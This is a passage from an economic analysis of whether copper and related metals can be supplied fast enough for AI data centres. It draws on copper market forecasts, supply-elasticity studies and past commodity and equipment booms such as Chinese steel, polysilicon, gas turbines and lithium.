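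The ICSG's short-term forecasts have already switched from a deficit to a surplus once. In late 2025 it expected a deficit of 150,000 tonnes for 2026, as Duan and Jackson (2025) reported in *Refined copper output growth to slow in 2026*. By April it expected a surplus of 96,000 tonnes. The group had cut its forecast of growth in mine output from 2.3% to 1.6%, according to Metal Radar's *Copper Market Forecast 2026/2027* (2026), but slower growth in demand and more recycling more than offset the lower mine forecast.

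A gap forecast is still useful for measuring how much has to change. Yergin and colleagues calculated that at the average copper price of 2025, $9,500 a tonne, only about 60% of planned projects would be profitable, even if every project overcame its other obstacles. The price would therefore probably have to rise for the rest to be built. EconoTimes' *Copper Demand Could Exceed Supply by 20 Million Metric Tons in 2050* (2026) reports a similar forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF, which estimated that closing a 20-million-tonne gap would require $332 billion of investment in mines. The leading technology companies spent more than that on capital projects in 2025 alone, so money on this scale exists, but mines also take time to build.

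### How long a mine takes

A new copper mine takes 17 years on average from discovery to first production, based on Yergin and colleagues' sample of 214 mines. Exploration, feasibility studies, environmental assessments, permits and lawsuits take over 12 of those years, and construction and start-up take the remaining five or so. The total rose from 13 years for mines that opened in the late 2000s to 18 for those that opened in the early 2020s. At the average pace, a mine that opens in 2030 works a deposit geologists found around 2013, and a deposit found now would come into production too late to supply this decade's AI data centres.

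Yergin and colleagues left out deposits with no planned opening date, so the true average is longer. But the 17 years include time when a deposit sat idle, so they can far exceed the time the work requires. A United Nations survey found the Cobre Panama deposit in 1968, the project lay dormant until 2003, and production began in 2019. Owners often leave a deposit alone until the price justifies a mine. Stricter permitting is the usual explanation for why newer mines have taken longer than those that opened in the late 2000s, but the earlier mines also opened during a commodity boom, when owners had more reason to hurry. For a project that already has its permits and finance, the relevant figure is the last five years of the process.

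Copper ore is also getting poorer. South American mines extracted 1.3 tonnes of copper from every 100 tonnes of ore in 2000 and now extract 0.7. They have to dig and crush nearly twice as much ore to get the same amount of copper, which raises the cost of new output even when permits come quickly.

Other sources can supply copper sooner than a new mine can. Expansions of existing mines make up 48% of the new supply in Yergin and colleagues' list of projects. The owners already have roads, power and a processing plant, and drilling next to a known deposit is less risky than exploring somewhere new. Companies now spend as much as 40% of their exploration budgets at existing mines.

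Restarts can be faster still, because the mine already exists. Cobre Panama, one of the world's 15 largest mines, shut after Panama's Supreme Court struck down its contract in November 2023. S&P Global (2026) puts the lost output at 300,000 tonnes a year, enough for 6 to 11 GW of data centres. The mine was still closed in January 2026, although the government was again open to negotiations. The obstacle was political, as it was for most of the cancelled power projects that Goldman Sachs counted.

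The supply of scrap responds to price more readily than mining does, because dealers can collect and sort more of it without opening a mine. Buildings, cables, cars and machines contain over 450 million tonnes of copper, about 16 years of demand, but most of it is still in use, and recyclers can't get it until someone demolishes the building or scraps the car.

Aluminium conducts about 60% as well as copper, so an aluminium cable needs a cross-section about two thirds larger to carry the same current. The extra size matters little for an overhead line but a lot in a crowded server hall, where thick cables block airflow. Yergin and colleagues think manufacturers have already made most of the easy switches from copper to aluminium, but they list air conditioners, transformers, vehicles and construction as areas where a high copper price could cause more. Those switches would benefit AI companies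 even if they don't use aluminium themselves, because each one leaves more copper for other buyers.

### The copper market in late 2026

Copper was setting records above $14,700 a tonne in early September, according to Reuters' *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data* (2026). Chile, which mines about a quarter of the world's copper, had its weakest second quarter of output in roughly 19 years, and Morgan Stanley expected world mine output to be flat or lower in 2026, which could make it the first annual fall since 2017 (Calloway, *Copper's Record Rally Collides With Chile's Weakest Output in Years*, 2026). War in the Middle East and a Chinese export ban had also disrupted the supply of sulphuric acid, which producers use to dissolve metal out of ore in a process that supplies about a fifth of the world's refined copper. Els's *Acid test* (2026) reported in July that the International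 Energy Agency had warned that the supply outlook had "worsened considerably".

But the record prices did not come from a worldwide shortage. Smith's *US tariff threat upends copper surplus as prices test all-time peak* (2026) reported analysts' view that traders were draining stocks elsewhere to ship copper to the US before a possible import tariff. The US had considered a tariff of 15% in 2027 and 30% in 2028, according to SMM's *The U.S. Copper Tariff Trade Is Fading* (2026). Stocks at the American exchange rose from 320,000 to nearly 770,000 short tons, an increase of about 410,000 tonnes. That is over four times the surplus the ICSG had forecast for the whole year.

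Copper in Shanghai then lost 14% in November, its largest monthly fall since 2011. Wang Wei, an analyst at Galaxy Futures, told 中新经纬 (*铜价大跌，原因找到了*, 2026) that traders had lowered their expectations of both tariffs and AI growth, and that the fall had erased nearly all the gain from enthusiasm about AI. London copper traded at about $12,050 a tonne on 4 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *LME伦铜跌幅扩大，现跌3.0%，最新报12050.92美元/吨* (2026).

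Copper for immediate delivery stayed scarce in China even as the price fell, and buyers there paid a record premium for it. Smelters, which turn mined concentrate into metal, normally charge for their work, but in the first three quarters of 2026 they paid about $240 a tonne on average to get concentrate, a sign that there is too little ore for existing smelters. Some relief may come from the US, where owners of copper stockpiles have started asking logistics companies about exports, as MiningMX's *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand* (2026) reported.

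*Copper surplus to widen as refined output rebounds* (Jamasmie, 2026) reports that the ICSG expects the surplus to more than triple in 2027 despite demand from AI. The group has been wrong before about whether the market would be in surplus or deficit, and the gaps it forecasts are small relative to a market of 28 million tonnes. Still, neither the price nor the forecasts suggest that data centre builders are having trouble getting copper today. The price also moves with expectations about AI and tariffs, so a record high is poor evidence that these builders are running out of metal.

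### By-product metals and export controls

Some metals matter to AI far more than their tonnage suggests. Manufacturers use gallium in power electronics and germanium in optical fibre. Turbine makers add rhenium to the alloys in some of their hottest blades, especially in jet engines and the small turbines derived from them. Some AI companies are buying these small turbines for on-site power. The world produces only tens of tonnes of rhenium a year.

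Almost nobody opens a mine for gallium, germanium or rhenium. Gallium comes mainly from refineries that process aluminium ore, and germanium largely from zinc smelters. Rhenium comes mostly from processing molybdenum, which is often a by-product of copper mining. A copper mine earns so little from rhenium that its owner would not expand it even if the rhenium price doubled. Processors can raise rhenium output by recovering more of what already passes through their plants, but beyond that, output depends on demand for copper. Buyers can adjust more easily than producers. Turbine makers have responded to past price rises by recycling old blades and developing alloys with less rhenium.

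Governments can cut off these supplies more easily than copper because so few countries refine them. China, which produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium, banned exports of gallium and germanium to the US in December 2024 and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. Yergin and colleagues point to rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets. Once processing was concentrated in one place, export controls put factories in other countries at risk because they had no other supplier. They see a similar but milder risk in copper. China has 12 million of the world's 29 million tonnes of smelting capacity and took 66% of traded copper concentrate in 2024, up from 43% in 2015. Its modern smelters also recover by-products such as selenium and tellurium, so control over copper processing brings some control over those metals too.

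The problem is easier to prepare for because the quantities are small. A turbine maker could store several years' supply of rhenium in one room, but several years' supply of copper for a fleet of data centres would not fit. An export ban is therefore most dangerous to companies that hold no stock. It could stop their production within months, even when the metal is a tiny part of the cost.

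## What supply-elasticity estimates say

Two numbers determine how far the copper price has to rise to close a gap between demand and supply. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which output grows when the price rises 1%, and the demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall. If the supply elasticity is 0.4, a 10% price rise raises copper output by 4%. Both elasticities are usually larger over longer periods, because a price that stays high for years gives producers a reason to open mines and buyers a reason to redesign their products.

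### Why comparing price and output misleads

Comparing past changes in price with past changes in output can give a misleading estimate of supply elasticity, because metal prices rise for two reasons. Sometimes buyers want more metal, and producers respond by making more. At other times, an interruption reduces output, and that raises the price. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz was one such interruption. The Middle East makes about 8% of the world's aluminium, and several smelters there cut production when the market was already tight, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA).

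Suppose producers raise output by 4% whenever stronger demand lifts the price by 10%, so the elasticity of supply is 0.4. In one year, stronger demand lifts the price by 10%. In another, a strike cuts output by 3% and the price again rises by 10%. An economist who averages the two years will find that output rose 0.5% for a 10% price rise, and will estimate the elasticity at 0.05 instead of 0.4.

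The error can be nearly this large in practice. Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Minerals*, studied eight metals using production records from 318 mines in 43 countries. They got elasticities of 0.05 to 0.2 when they compared output with price, but an average of about 0.5 when they used only the price changes caused by demand for the metal being studied.

### How Boer and colleagues isolate demand

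*Energy Transition Metals* (Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer, 2022) estimates supply elasticities for copper, nickel, cobalt and lithium over periods of up to 20 years. It examines whether metals would hold back the switch to clean energy, a question much like the one about AI. The International Monetary Fund published the first version in 2021, and an economics journal published the paper in 2024.

The estimates for each metal use yearly figures for world output, inflation-adjusted price, and bulk-cargo freight rates, which tend to rise when the world economy is busy. The copper data begin in 1879, nickel in 1900, cobalt in 1925 and lithium in 1955. Long records are necessary because mines take so long to open that a few decades contain only a few complete booms.

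They then fitted a set of equations called a vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from the previous four years of all three. Whatever the equations fail to predict is a surprise, or "shock". Boer and colleagues attributed the surprises to three causes by the direction in which each variable moved:

| Cause | World economic activity | Metal output | Metal price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger demand for all commodities | Up | Up | Up |
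| Better supply of this metal | Up | Up | Down |
| Stronger demand for this metal alone | Down | Up | Up |

Only stronger demand for one metal shows how its producers respond to price, without a general boom or a strike confusing the picture. (Economic activity goes down in that row because dearer metal raises costs elsewhere.)

Many different sets of estimates fit the table, so Boer and colleagues narrowed the choice using history. For copper, an acceptable set had to make weapons demand during the Vietnam War the main cause of the 1966 price rise. For cobalt and lithium, it had to make demand for electric-car batteries the main cause of the price rises in 2017. They kept 1,000 sets that passed and reported the median. The elasticity over any period is the cumulative response of output to a demand surprise, divided by the cumulative response of price:

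| Metal | Supply elasticity in the same year | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Nickel | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| Cobalt | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Lithium | 1.25 | 2.01 |

Within a year, producers can only recycle more and run existing mines harder. Over 20 years they can also explore, open new mines and improve their methods. Lithium supply responds the most to price, partly because much of it is extracted from salty water pumped out of the ground. A new pumping site takes up to 7 years to develop, far less than the average mine. When the lithium price more than doubled in 2017, output rose by over 80% that year.

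The cobalt figure is less trustworthy. Cobalt is mostly a by-product, and Vertier and colleagues found that a mine's output of by-products follows the price of its main metal and hardly responds to the by-products' own prices. Cobalt also had no public exchange price until the 2010s, which makes the older data less reliable.

The long-run elasticity estimate for copper is sensitive to the choice of data. Boer and colleagues first dropped their assumption that higher copper prices slow the economy. Instead, they used cotton prices to separate general demand from copper-specific demand, since a general boom raises cotton prices and a copper boom doesn't. The elasticities barely changed, at 0.39 and 0.81. But when they started the data in 1955, the 20-year elasticity fell from 0.86 to 0.31. When they measured economic activity by world GDP instead of freight rates, it fell to 0.20, no higher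 than the first-year elasticity.

They prefer the higher estimate because the longer record covers more booms and because GDP includes services, which use little metal. They acknowledge that this choice also produces lower price forecasts. In a scenario where the world heads for net-zero emissions and copper use doubles by 2040, the copper price peaks at about $8,100 a tonne (in 2020 dollars) with their preferred model and $22,000 with the GDP version. Copper's price in early December 2026 was about $12,050, or roughly $9,500 in 2020 dollars, which is already above the lower peak even though the world is not on a net-zero path. This is only a weak reason to take the low elasticities seriously, because tariff stockpiling also pushed up prices in 2026.

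### How much the estimates differ

Bogmans, Pescatori and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Prices*, isolated demand in another way. They used jumps in copper use between 1960 and 2021 that occurred in one large country for reasons specific to that country. Such a jump raises the world price, so producers everywhere respond to a change they did not cause. They found that copper output did not respond in the same year, but the elasticity was 0.58 after one year and 0.94 after five. They chose among several versions of their method partly by checking whether the result had the expected sign, which may have pushed the estimates up a little.

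Vertier and colleagues estimated higher but erratic elasticities for copper: 1.3 in the first year, almost zero after four years and 1.7 after five. The margins of error are wide enough to include the other studies' long-run figures. Their method measures the change in each mine's output from an earlier year, so it misses the first output of new mines, which should matter most in the long run.

The most pessimistic estimate comes from Miller and Martínez (2026), in *The changing dynamics in global metal markets*. They found five-year elasticities close to zero for copper, aluminium and nickel, and pointed out that this contradicts Boer and colleagues. They used monthly data from 1995 to 2024, and their copper equations look back only twelve months. A model like this can show how existing mines react to a price rise but is likely to miss mines that open many years later. (They put copper's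 immediate elasticity at "0.8 per cent", which could mean either 0.8 or 0.008.)

| Source of the copper estimate | Data | First year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boer and colleagues, preferred version | World, yearly from 1879 | 0.40 | 0.86 after 20 years |
| Boer and colleagues, shorter record | World, yearly from 1955 | 0.24 | 0.31 after 20 years |
| Bogmans and colleagues | Countries, 1960–2021 | About 0 | 0.94 after 5 years |
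| Vertier and colleagues | Mines, 2000–2019 | 1.30 | 1.67 after 5 years |
| Miller and Martínez | World, monthly, 1995–2024 | Unclear | About 0 after 5 years |

Older estimates vary even more. Bogmans and colleagues cite a survey in which estimates of copper's long-run supply elasticity range from 0.87 to about 6. *Dahl Mineral Elasticity of Demand and Supply Database (MEDS)* (Dahl, 2020) is an attempt to catalogue all published elasticity estimates for minerals. *Understanding key mineral supply chain dynamics using economics informed material flow* collects 1,333 values from 65 publications, but the publications' methods differ so much that other researchers struggle to use the values.

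*What Drives Mineral Commodity Prices?* (Capliez, Grekou and colleagues, 2026) gathers 182 published supply elasticities for minerals, which average 0.33, and 525 demand elasticities, which average 0.15. Both averages are probably somewhat low, because the paper counts every statistically insignificant estimate as zero. Only 7% of the supply elasticities were above 1. *Understanding market sensitivity* (Shojaeddini, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that supply and demand both respond less than proportionally to price within a year for all 74 minerals studied.

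Supply may also have become less responsive to price. Capliez and colleagues repeated their estimates over a moving 50-year window and found that output has reacted less in recent decades, possibly because mining projects take longer. If supply has become less responsive, estimates from data starting in 1879 overstate how much today's mines respond. For copper, a reasonable range for the elasticity is 0 to 0.4 in the first year and 0.2 to 0.9 after five years or more.

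### From elasticities to prices

Suppose a new group of buyers, such as data centre builders, adds 3% to the demand for copper. The price rises until extra output and reduced purchases together make up the 3%. Each 1% on the price raises output by the supply elasticity and cuts purchases by the demand elasticity, so:

price rise ≈ demand shift ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If both elasticities are 0.2, the price rises by about 7.5% (3 ÷ 0.4). Producers then supply 1.5% more copper, and buyers use 1.5% less than they had planned. The US Geological Survey also uses supply and demand elasticities, along with spare production capacity, to estimate how mineral prices would change if foreign trade broke down.

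The published estimates give a wide range of answers for the same 3% shift:

| Elasticities used | Supply | Demand | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages collected by Capliez and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.15 | 6.3% |
| Bogmans and colleagues, after one year | 0.58 | 0.48 | 2.8% |
| Bogmans and colleagues, after five years | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.5% |
| Boer and colleagues, 20 years, preferred version | 0.86 | 0.15 | 3.0% |
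| Boer and colleagues, 20 years, GDP version | 0.20 | 0.15 | 8.6% |
| Miller and Martínez, after five years | 0 | 0.15 | 20% |

The last three rows use the average demand elasticity from Capliez and colleagues. The demand elasticity of 1.01 is very imprecise and could be close to zero, which would make the price rise in that row about 3%. In the first months after a surprise, both elasticities can be near zero, so the formula gives a very large price rise. In practice, traders reduce the jump by selling from stockpiles.

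The short-run elasticities matter more for AI than the 20-year ones. If AI's power needs grow 1.8-fold a year, they double about every 14 months, so demand will have grown much larger long before new mines can respond. If that pace lasted until 2029, AI's copper needs could approach a quarter of what the world uses today. For a change this big, the formula has to use logarithms. With supply and demand elasticities both at 0.2, a 25% increase in demand at a given price raises the price by about 75%.

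Yergin and colleagues forecast demand of 42 million tonnes and supply of 32 million in 2040. If both figures assume today's price, the same calculation gives the price rise that would close the gap. With a supply elasticity of 0.86 and a demand elasticity of 0.15, the price would rise by about 31% and the market would settle at 40 million tonnes. With both elasticities at 0.2, the price would roughly double and the market would settle at 37 million.

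These larger results are less reliable because the estimates come from much smaller changes. In Vertier and colleagues' data, demand specific to copper typically moved the price by about 3% a year, while the price typically moved by 22%. Nobody has observed how producers respond when one new industry adds a quarter to world demand within a few years. They might respond more strongly than usual, because high prices would make recycling and poor ores profitable, or less strongly, because permits and skilled workers would run short. Boer and colleagues assume that elasticities stay constant and list this assumption as a limitation.

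### What dearer copper costs a data centre

At 27 to 50 tonnes per megawatt, a 1 GW data centre contains 27,000 to 50,000 tonnes of copper. At $12,050 a tonne, the metal costs between $325 million and $600 million. (Finished cables and busbars cost more than the copper in them, but a rise in the copper price affects only the metal.)

Yergin and colleagues priced a 230-megawatt training site at $3 billion, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. Copper would make up 2.5 to 4.6% of that cost. The total looks too low to include the AI chips. If the chips and other computing equipment raised it to $40 billion per gigawatt, a round number assumed for illustration, copper's share would fall to between 0.8 and 1.5%.

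A 7.5% rise in the copper price would therefore add $24 million to $45 million to a site costing at least $13 billion, or less than 0.4%. Even the 75% rise would add no more than about 3.5%. An AI company is unlikely to cancel a data centre over either amount.

### Why AI companies can outbid other buyers

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall illustrated the general rule with plasterers, asking when they could raise their pay sharply without losing much work. Builders must have no good substitute for them, people must want houses badly enough to pay more, and plastering must be a small part of the cost of a house. Copper in a data centre meets the same conditions fairly well. Conversable Economist's *The importance of unimportant inventions* (2021) likewise says that a supplier whose product is necessary but cheap relative to the whole can raise its price without much resistance.

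The small share matters only under a condition that John Hicks, a later economist, added. As Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, explains, a small share makes buyers less sensitive to price only if customers can give up the final product more easily than its makers can replace the input. A standard formula shows why, assuming that the prices of other inputs stay the same:

demand elasticity for the input = share × product elasticity + (1 − share) × substitution elasticity

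The product elasticity measures how much customers cut back when the final product gets more expensive, and the substitution elasticity measures how easily its makers can switch to other inputs. If copper is 3% of a data centre's cost, and we use invented values of 1.5 for the product elasticity and 0.1 for the substitution elasticity, the elasticity of AI's demand for copper is 0.03 × 1.5 + 0.97 × 0.1 ≈ 0.14. If copper were half the cost, the elasticity would be 0.80. With a 3% share, a 10% rise in the copper price cuts AI's copper use by about 1.4%, mostly because each building uses less copper, and the number of buildings hardly changes.

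AI companies would therefore get nearly all the copper they wanted, and other buyers would use less. In the example of a 3% shift, AI companies want an extra 840,000 tonnes a year. With both elasticities at 0.2, about half of that would come from extra output and half from other buyers using less. If producers could not raise output, the price would rise by 15% and other buyers would use 840,000 tonnes less.

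But copper is also a small part of the cost of a car or a house. Marshall's rule applies to those buyers too, so they will not readily buy less, which helps to explain why economists find such low demand elasticities for metals. Copper prices have to rise a long way before enough buyers drop out. AI companies have an advantage over other buyers only if they would lose more by going without copper. This is plausible while their revenue is growing quickly, but the advantage would disappear if investors lost confidence in AI. Outbidding other buyers also gets harder as AI's share of the market grows, because those who can most easily do without copper leave first. Some of the remaining buyers would then be the makers of cables and transformers that AI companies need.

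### Goods that buyers have to queue for

A company can outbid other buyers most easily for goods that anyone can buy at the going price, such as refined copper, which trades on open exchanges and varies little from one tonne to the next. Large power transformers are custom-built, and factories mostly fill orders in turn, so a company that offers more money but orders late may still have to wait behind a utility that ordered two years earlier. Even if the company could buy the utility's transformer, it might not suit the company's site.

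The late buyer would pay to jump the queue. If capital costs 10% a year, a finished $13 billion data centre standing idle for lack of a transformer costs its owner $1.3 billion a year. The owner can spend some of that money to shorten the wait, for instance by reserving a slot or taking over another customer's place. But the manufacturer decides whether to allow this, and it may prefer to protect utilities that will still order transformers after the AI boom ends. Paying more is therefore a less dependable way to get scarce equipment than to get scarce metal.

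Queues also make elasticities hard to measure. Suppose orders at a factory double, and it raises output by 20% without changing its price. Dividing 20% by a price change of zero gives an infinite supply elasticity, even though customers are waiting longer. An economist would need to treat the longer wait as part of the price, but few datasets record waiting times.

This is one reason there are hundreds of elasticity estimates for minerals and very few for transformers, turbines or switchgear. The copper estimates are a poor substitute for equipment estimates. A manufacturer can usually add a production line faster than a mining company can open a mine, which suggests that equipment output should respond more strongly to price. But Vertier and colleagues found that mines respond less when a few of them produce most of a metal. If factories behave the same way, output of equipment that depends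 on a handful of suppliers could respond less strongly than copper output.

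## What past commodity and equipment booms show

Past booms are better evidence than elasticities of what happens when demand exceeds supply for years, because elasticities describe how supply usually responds to a modest change in price. Chinese industry, solar panel makers, American power companies and electric car makers all kept growing when something they needed ran short, though they paid more for it. The car industry was an exception, losing production of millions of vehicles in 2021 because it couldn't get enough cheap chips.

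### How economists measure supercycles

A commodity supercycle is a decades-long rise and fall in real commodity prices around their long-run trend, driven mainly by demand. To find one, economists adjust a long record of yearly prices for inflation, then split it into three parts using a band-pass filter, which isolates movements within a chosen range of lengths. Movements longer than 70 years count as the trend, those of 20 to 70 years as the supercycle, and shorter ones as ordinary ups and downs.

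Erten and Ocampo (2013), in *Super Cycles of Commodity Prices Since the Mid-Nineteenth Century*, identified four supercycles between 1865 and 2010. Each lasted 30 to 40 years and took prices 20 to 40% above and below the trend. Those figures average over many commodities. Ocampo gave separate results for metals in a talk at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), *Super-Cycles of Commodity Prices Since the Mid-Nineteenth Century* (2013):

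| Metals cycle | Peak | Price rise | Years rising | Price fall | Years falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1921 | 1916 | 106% | 31 | 70% | 5 |
| 1921–1945 | 1929 | 67% | 8 | 52% | 16 |
| 1945–1999 | 1956 | 98% | 11 | 47% | 43 |
| From 1999 | 2007 | 202% | 8 | Unfinished in 2010 | Unfinished in 2010 |

The cycles vary in length from 24 to 54 years, so they give little basis for predicting how long the next one will last. The rising phase matters most for AI because buyers are then competing for scarce metal. It lasted 8 to 11 years in the last three cycles.

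Jacks (2013), in *From Boom to Bust*, applied the same kind of filter to 40 commodities and counted only cycles that moved prices at least 20% from the trend. He found complete cycles from 1903 to 1932 and from 1965 to 1996, and another that began in 1996 and peaked in 2010. He did not find the mid-century cycle that Erten and Ocampo identify. An update of the data to 2023, *From boom to bust*, counts the latest cycle as complete and close to its low point. Jacks links the three cycles to the industrialisation of the United States, the rebuilding of Europe and Japan, and the industrialisation of China.

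The filter is least reliable at the end of the record, which is the part needed to judge a boom still under way. When Jacks left out the data after 2010, the estimated trend for 2010 was 16% higher, and the filter could no longer show whether prices had peaked.

The economist Christopher Gilbert has a more basic objection, that the filter can find long cycles where none exist. According to Scientia's *A Thorough Inquiry into Copper Super-Cycles* (2024), he generated 10,000 artificial price records in which the price moved at random from one year to the next, and the filter produced cycles of about 40 years from them. A random series can drift away from a smooth trend for decades, and the filter counts that drift as a cycle. The real record is too short to show whether the cycles exist, since 120 years of copper prices have room for only three cycles of 40 years. When Gilbert used a model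 in which the trend itself could shift, the long cycles disappeared and much of the variation in price turned out to be permanent.

Metal prices tripled in the 2000s, whether or not economists call the episode a supercycle. But the dates of past supercycles don't help predict when the next one will start or end. If Gilbert is right, prices may not return to their old level once new mines open.

### What causes the booms

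Jacks and Stuermer (2018), in *What Drives Commodity Price Booms and Busts?*, divided the price changes of 15 commodities since 1870 among three causes. Unexpected growth in the world economy accounted for 31%, and changes in supply, caused by events such as strikes and the formation of cartels, accounted for 20%. The remaining 49% came from stockpiling and changes in demand for individual commodities. Unexpected growth affected prices for up to ten years, and changes in supply did so for up to five. Stuermer (2017), in *Demand Shocks Fuel Commodity Price Booms and Busts*, adds that busts usually come about ten years after booms, when industrialisation slows and supply catches up.

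Demand from AI belongs mostly in the 49%, because data centres need copper and steel in different proportions from the rest of the economy. To tell the three causes apart, Jacks and Stuermer had to assume that demand of this kind has no lasting effect on how much producers make. Their results therefore can't show how producers respond to a single new industry, and individual cases are more useful for that.

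### China's copper and steel

China's copper use grew by about 16% a year in the 2000s (Coates and Luu, *China's emergence in global commodity markets*). Its steel output grew by almost 20% a year and rose from 15% to about 45% of the world total (Holloway, Roberts and Rush, 2010, *China's Steel Industry*).

Producers were not ready when demand rose sharply in 2003. Metal prices had been low for two decades, so mining companies had explored and built little. In 2002 the main steelmaking countries other than China even agreed to close plants equal to 14% of world output, according to *The Mining Industry* (2011), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia. Economic forecasters underestimated China's growth every year from 1999 to 2007, and mining companies took years to believe that the demand would last. Their investment as a share of the economy did not rise above its historical average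 until the second half of the 2000s.

The average copper price rose more than fivefold, from about $1,560 a tonne in 2002 to $8,800 in 2011. Metal prices then began a long decline, which the IMF's *Commodity Special Feature* (2015) attributes to the mines that companies had started during the boom and to buyers who had cut back because of high prices. Iron ore prices also peaked in 2011, then fell as new supply arrived and Chinese steel output grew more slowly. Supply therefore took about eight years to catch up, and companies spent several of those years deciding whether to invest.

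In the meantime, much of the additional copper China used came from a drop in use elsewhere. The Northern Miner's *Copper mine output up 19% over past decade* reports that China's yearly use rose by 5.3 million tonnes from 2000 to 2009, while the world's rose by only 3.0 million. Use outside China therefore fell by 2.3 million tonnes, or 17%. High prices were only one reason for the fall. Recession also cut demand in 2008 and 2009, and the statistics count copper where a factory turns it into products, so a cable plant moving from Ohio to Guangdong would add its copper use to China's total. Recycling responded more than mining did, with output of refined copper growing by 39% from scrap and 22% from ore over the period. In 2008 and 2009 many mines produced less than they could have because of poor ore, strikes, breakdowns and production cuts.

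None of this visibly slowed China, whose copper use roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2011. China might have grown even faster with cheap metal, but there is no way to observe that. But if AI's power capacity keeps growing 1.8-fold a year, its yearly copper needs will rise by 3 to 6 million tonnes in the three years from 2026 to 2029, an increase that took China nine years.

### Silicon for solar panels

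Solar panels provide a case with growth closer to AI's. Most contain polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon that chipmakers also use. Chipmakers had dominated the market, buying a steady 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes a year. Then Germany sharply raised its subsidies for solar power in 2004, and world output of panels grew more than fivefold in four years. By the middle of the decade, solar companies were buying almost half of all polysilicon, according to pv magazine's *What's next for polysilicon?*

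MIT Technology Review (2008) reported that the price of polysilicon for immediate delivery rose from $24 a kilogram in 2003 to $400 in 2007. It peaked at $475 in April 2008, nearly twenty times the 2003 price. Most panel makers bought under long-term contracts and paid less, but contract prices also rose fivefold, from $40 in 2004 to over $200.

Polysilicon made up as much as a third of the cost of a solar panel, a far larger share than copper has in a data centre. The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008) described how the shortage stopped a fall in panel prices that had lasted about 40 years. The industry kept growing, although Leonard (2009), in *Solar power gets a break*, recalled worrying in 2005 that expensive silicon would stifle it. He wrote that the industry "never even seemed to notice". Manufacturers cut thinner wafers to get more panels from each kilogram, and some made panels without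 polysilicon. Subsidies mattered more than these changes. The German government guaranteed a price for solar electricity for 20 years, so customers could still make money with expensive panels. AI companies have no such guarantee, and depend on revenue and on investors' willingness to keep funding them.

A new polysilicon plant takes about two years to build and bring to full output, even in China today, according to Bernreuter's *Why the pork cycle has returned to the polysilicon market*. The shortage lasted four years. Producers had reason to hesitate at first, because their industry had swung between shortage and glut every seven or eight years since 1981. Once they were convinced to expand, they built too much capacity. Boughton reported that the research firm iSuppli expected supply to double in 2009 while demand grew by 34%. By July 2009 the price had fallen 88% from its peak, to $55,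 according to Bernreuter Research's *The crash of the polysilicon price was merely a matter of time*. The financial crisis made the fall steeper, but the new plants would have brought the price down without it.

### The American gas-plant boom

The United States has already had one rush for gas turbines. In the late 1990s, new rules let independent companies build power plants and sell electricity at market prices. Gas was cheap, and combined-cycle plants, which use a turbine's hot exhaust to generate extra electricity, had become very efficient. Developers added roughly 10 GW of gas plants in 1999 and almost 60 GW in 2002. Annual additions therefore grew about 80% a year, the same rate at which AI's power needs are growing now.

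Turbine makers kept up with demand better than mining companies did. They expanded their factories, and American buyers could take a larger share of their output because the Asian financial crisis had reduced orders from elsewhere. Even so, by 2000 General Electric had sold its output several years ahead. Turbine prices rose by tens of per cent, not several-fold. Developers competed mainly for delivery dates, and some bought and sold places in the queue.

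The turbine shortage ended within about three years because buyers disappeared. So many new plants were running that electricity prices fell, while gas got more expensive. The energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001, and lenders turned against similar companies. Developers cancelled orders or resold turbines they had never unpacked. Mirant and NRG Energy, two of the largest developers, filed for bankruptcy in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005.

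Turbine makers were left with factories they didn't need. They went through another slump in the late 2010s, when Siemens announced 6,900 job cuts and General Electric wrote off about $22 billion, mostly from its purchase of a rival's power business. A manufacturer with this history will want firm orders and deposits before it builds another production line, and this caution worries Horton. Mining companies were similarly cautious in the early 2000s, after two lean decades. In both industries, losses from one glut contributed to the next shortage by making companies reluctant to expand.

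The boom shows that makers of heavy equipment can supply a market that grows sixfold in three years. But their factories had spare capacity when it began, and it ended before anyone learned whether they could have met another doubling of demand.

### Lithium for electric cars

Electric car sales rose from about 3 million in 2020 to over 6 million in 2021 and 10 million in 2022. In China, the largest market, the price of lithium carbonate went from around 50,000 yuan a tonne at the start of 2021 to nearly 600,000 in November 2022. A mid-sized car battery needs about 40 kilograms of lithium carbonate, which cost roughly $300 before the boom and more than $3,000 at the peak.

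Many battery makers paid less under older contracts, and average battery prices rose by only about 7% in 2022, though this was the first rise in more than a decade. Electric car sales kept growing, to 14 million in 2023 and 17 million in 2024. Their growth rate fell from over 100% in 2021 to about 60% in 2022 and 40% in 2023. Expensive lithium may have contributed. But growth slowed again in 2024, to about 20%, when lithium was cheap, so other causes, such as subsidy cuts and a larger starting base, must also have played a part.

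Lithium supply caught up in about two years, faster than in any of the other booms. Boer and colleagues estimated that lithium had the highest supply elasticity of the metals they studied. It also had an advantage in 2021 because an earlier boom, which ended in 2018, had left idle mines. For example, the Wodgina mine in Australia closed in 2019 and reopened in 2022. World output more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, and the price had fallen back to about 100,000 yuan by the end of 2023. Several mining companies then shut mines again.

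Copper had less idle capacity in 2026. The Cobre Panama mine is the obvious exception, but it can't reopen without the government's agreement, even if copper prices rise.

### A cheap part that stopped production

A buyer can't always outbid others for an input, even one that makes up a tiny share of its costs. Many of the chips that carmakers lacked in 2021 cost a few dollars or less, and each held up the sale of a car worth tens of thousands. By various estimates, the shortage cut production by 8 to 11 million vehicles that year, in an industry that made about 80 million.

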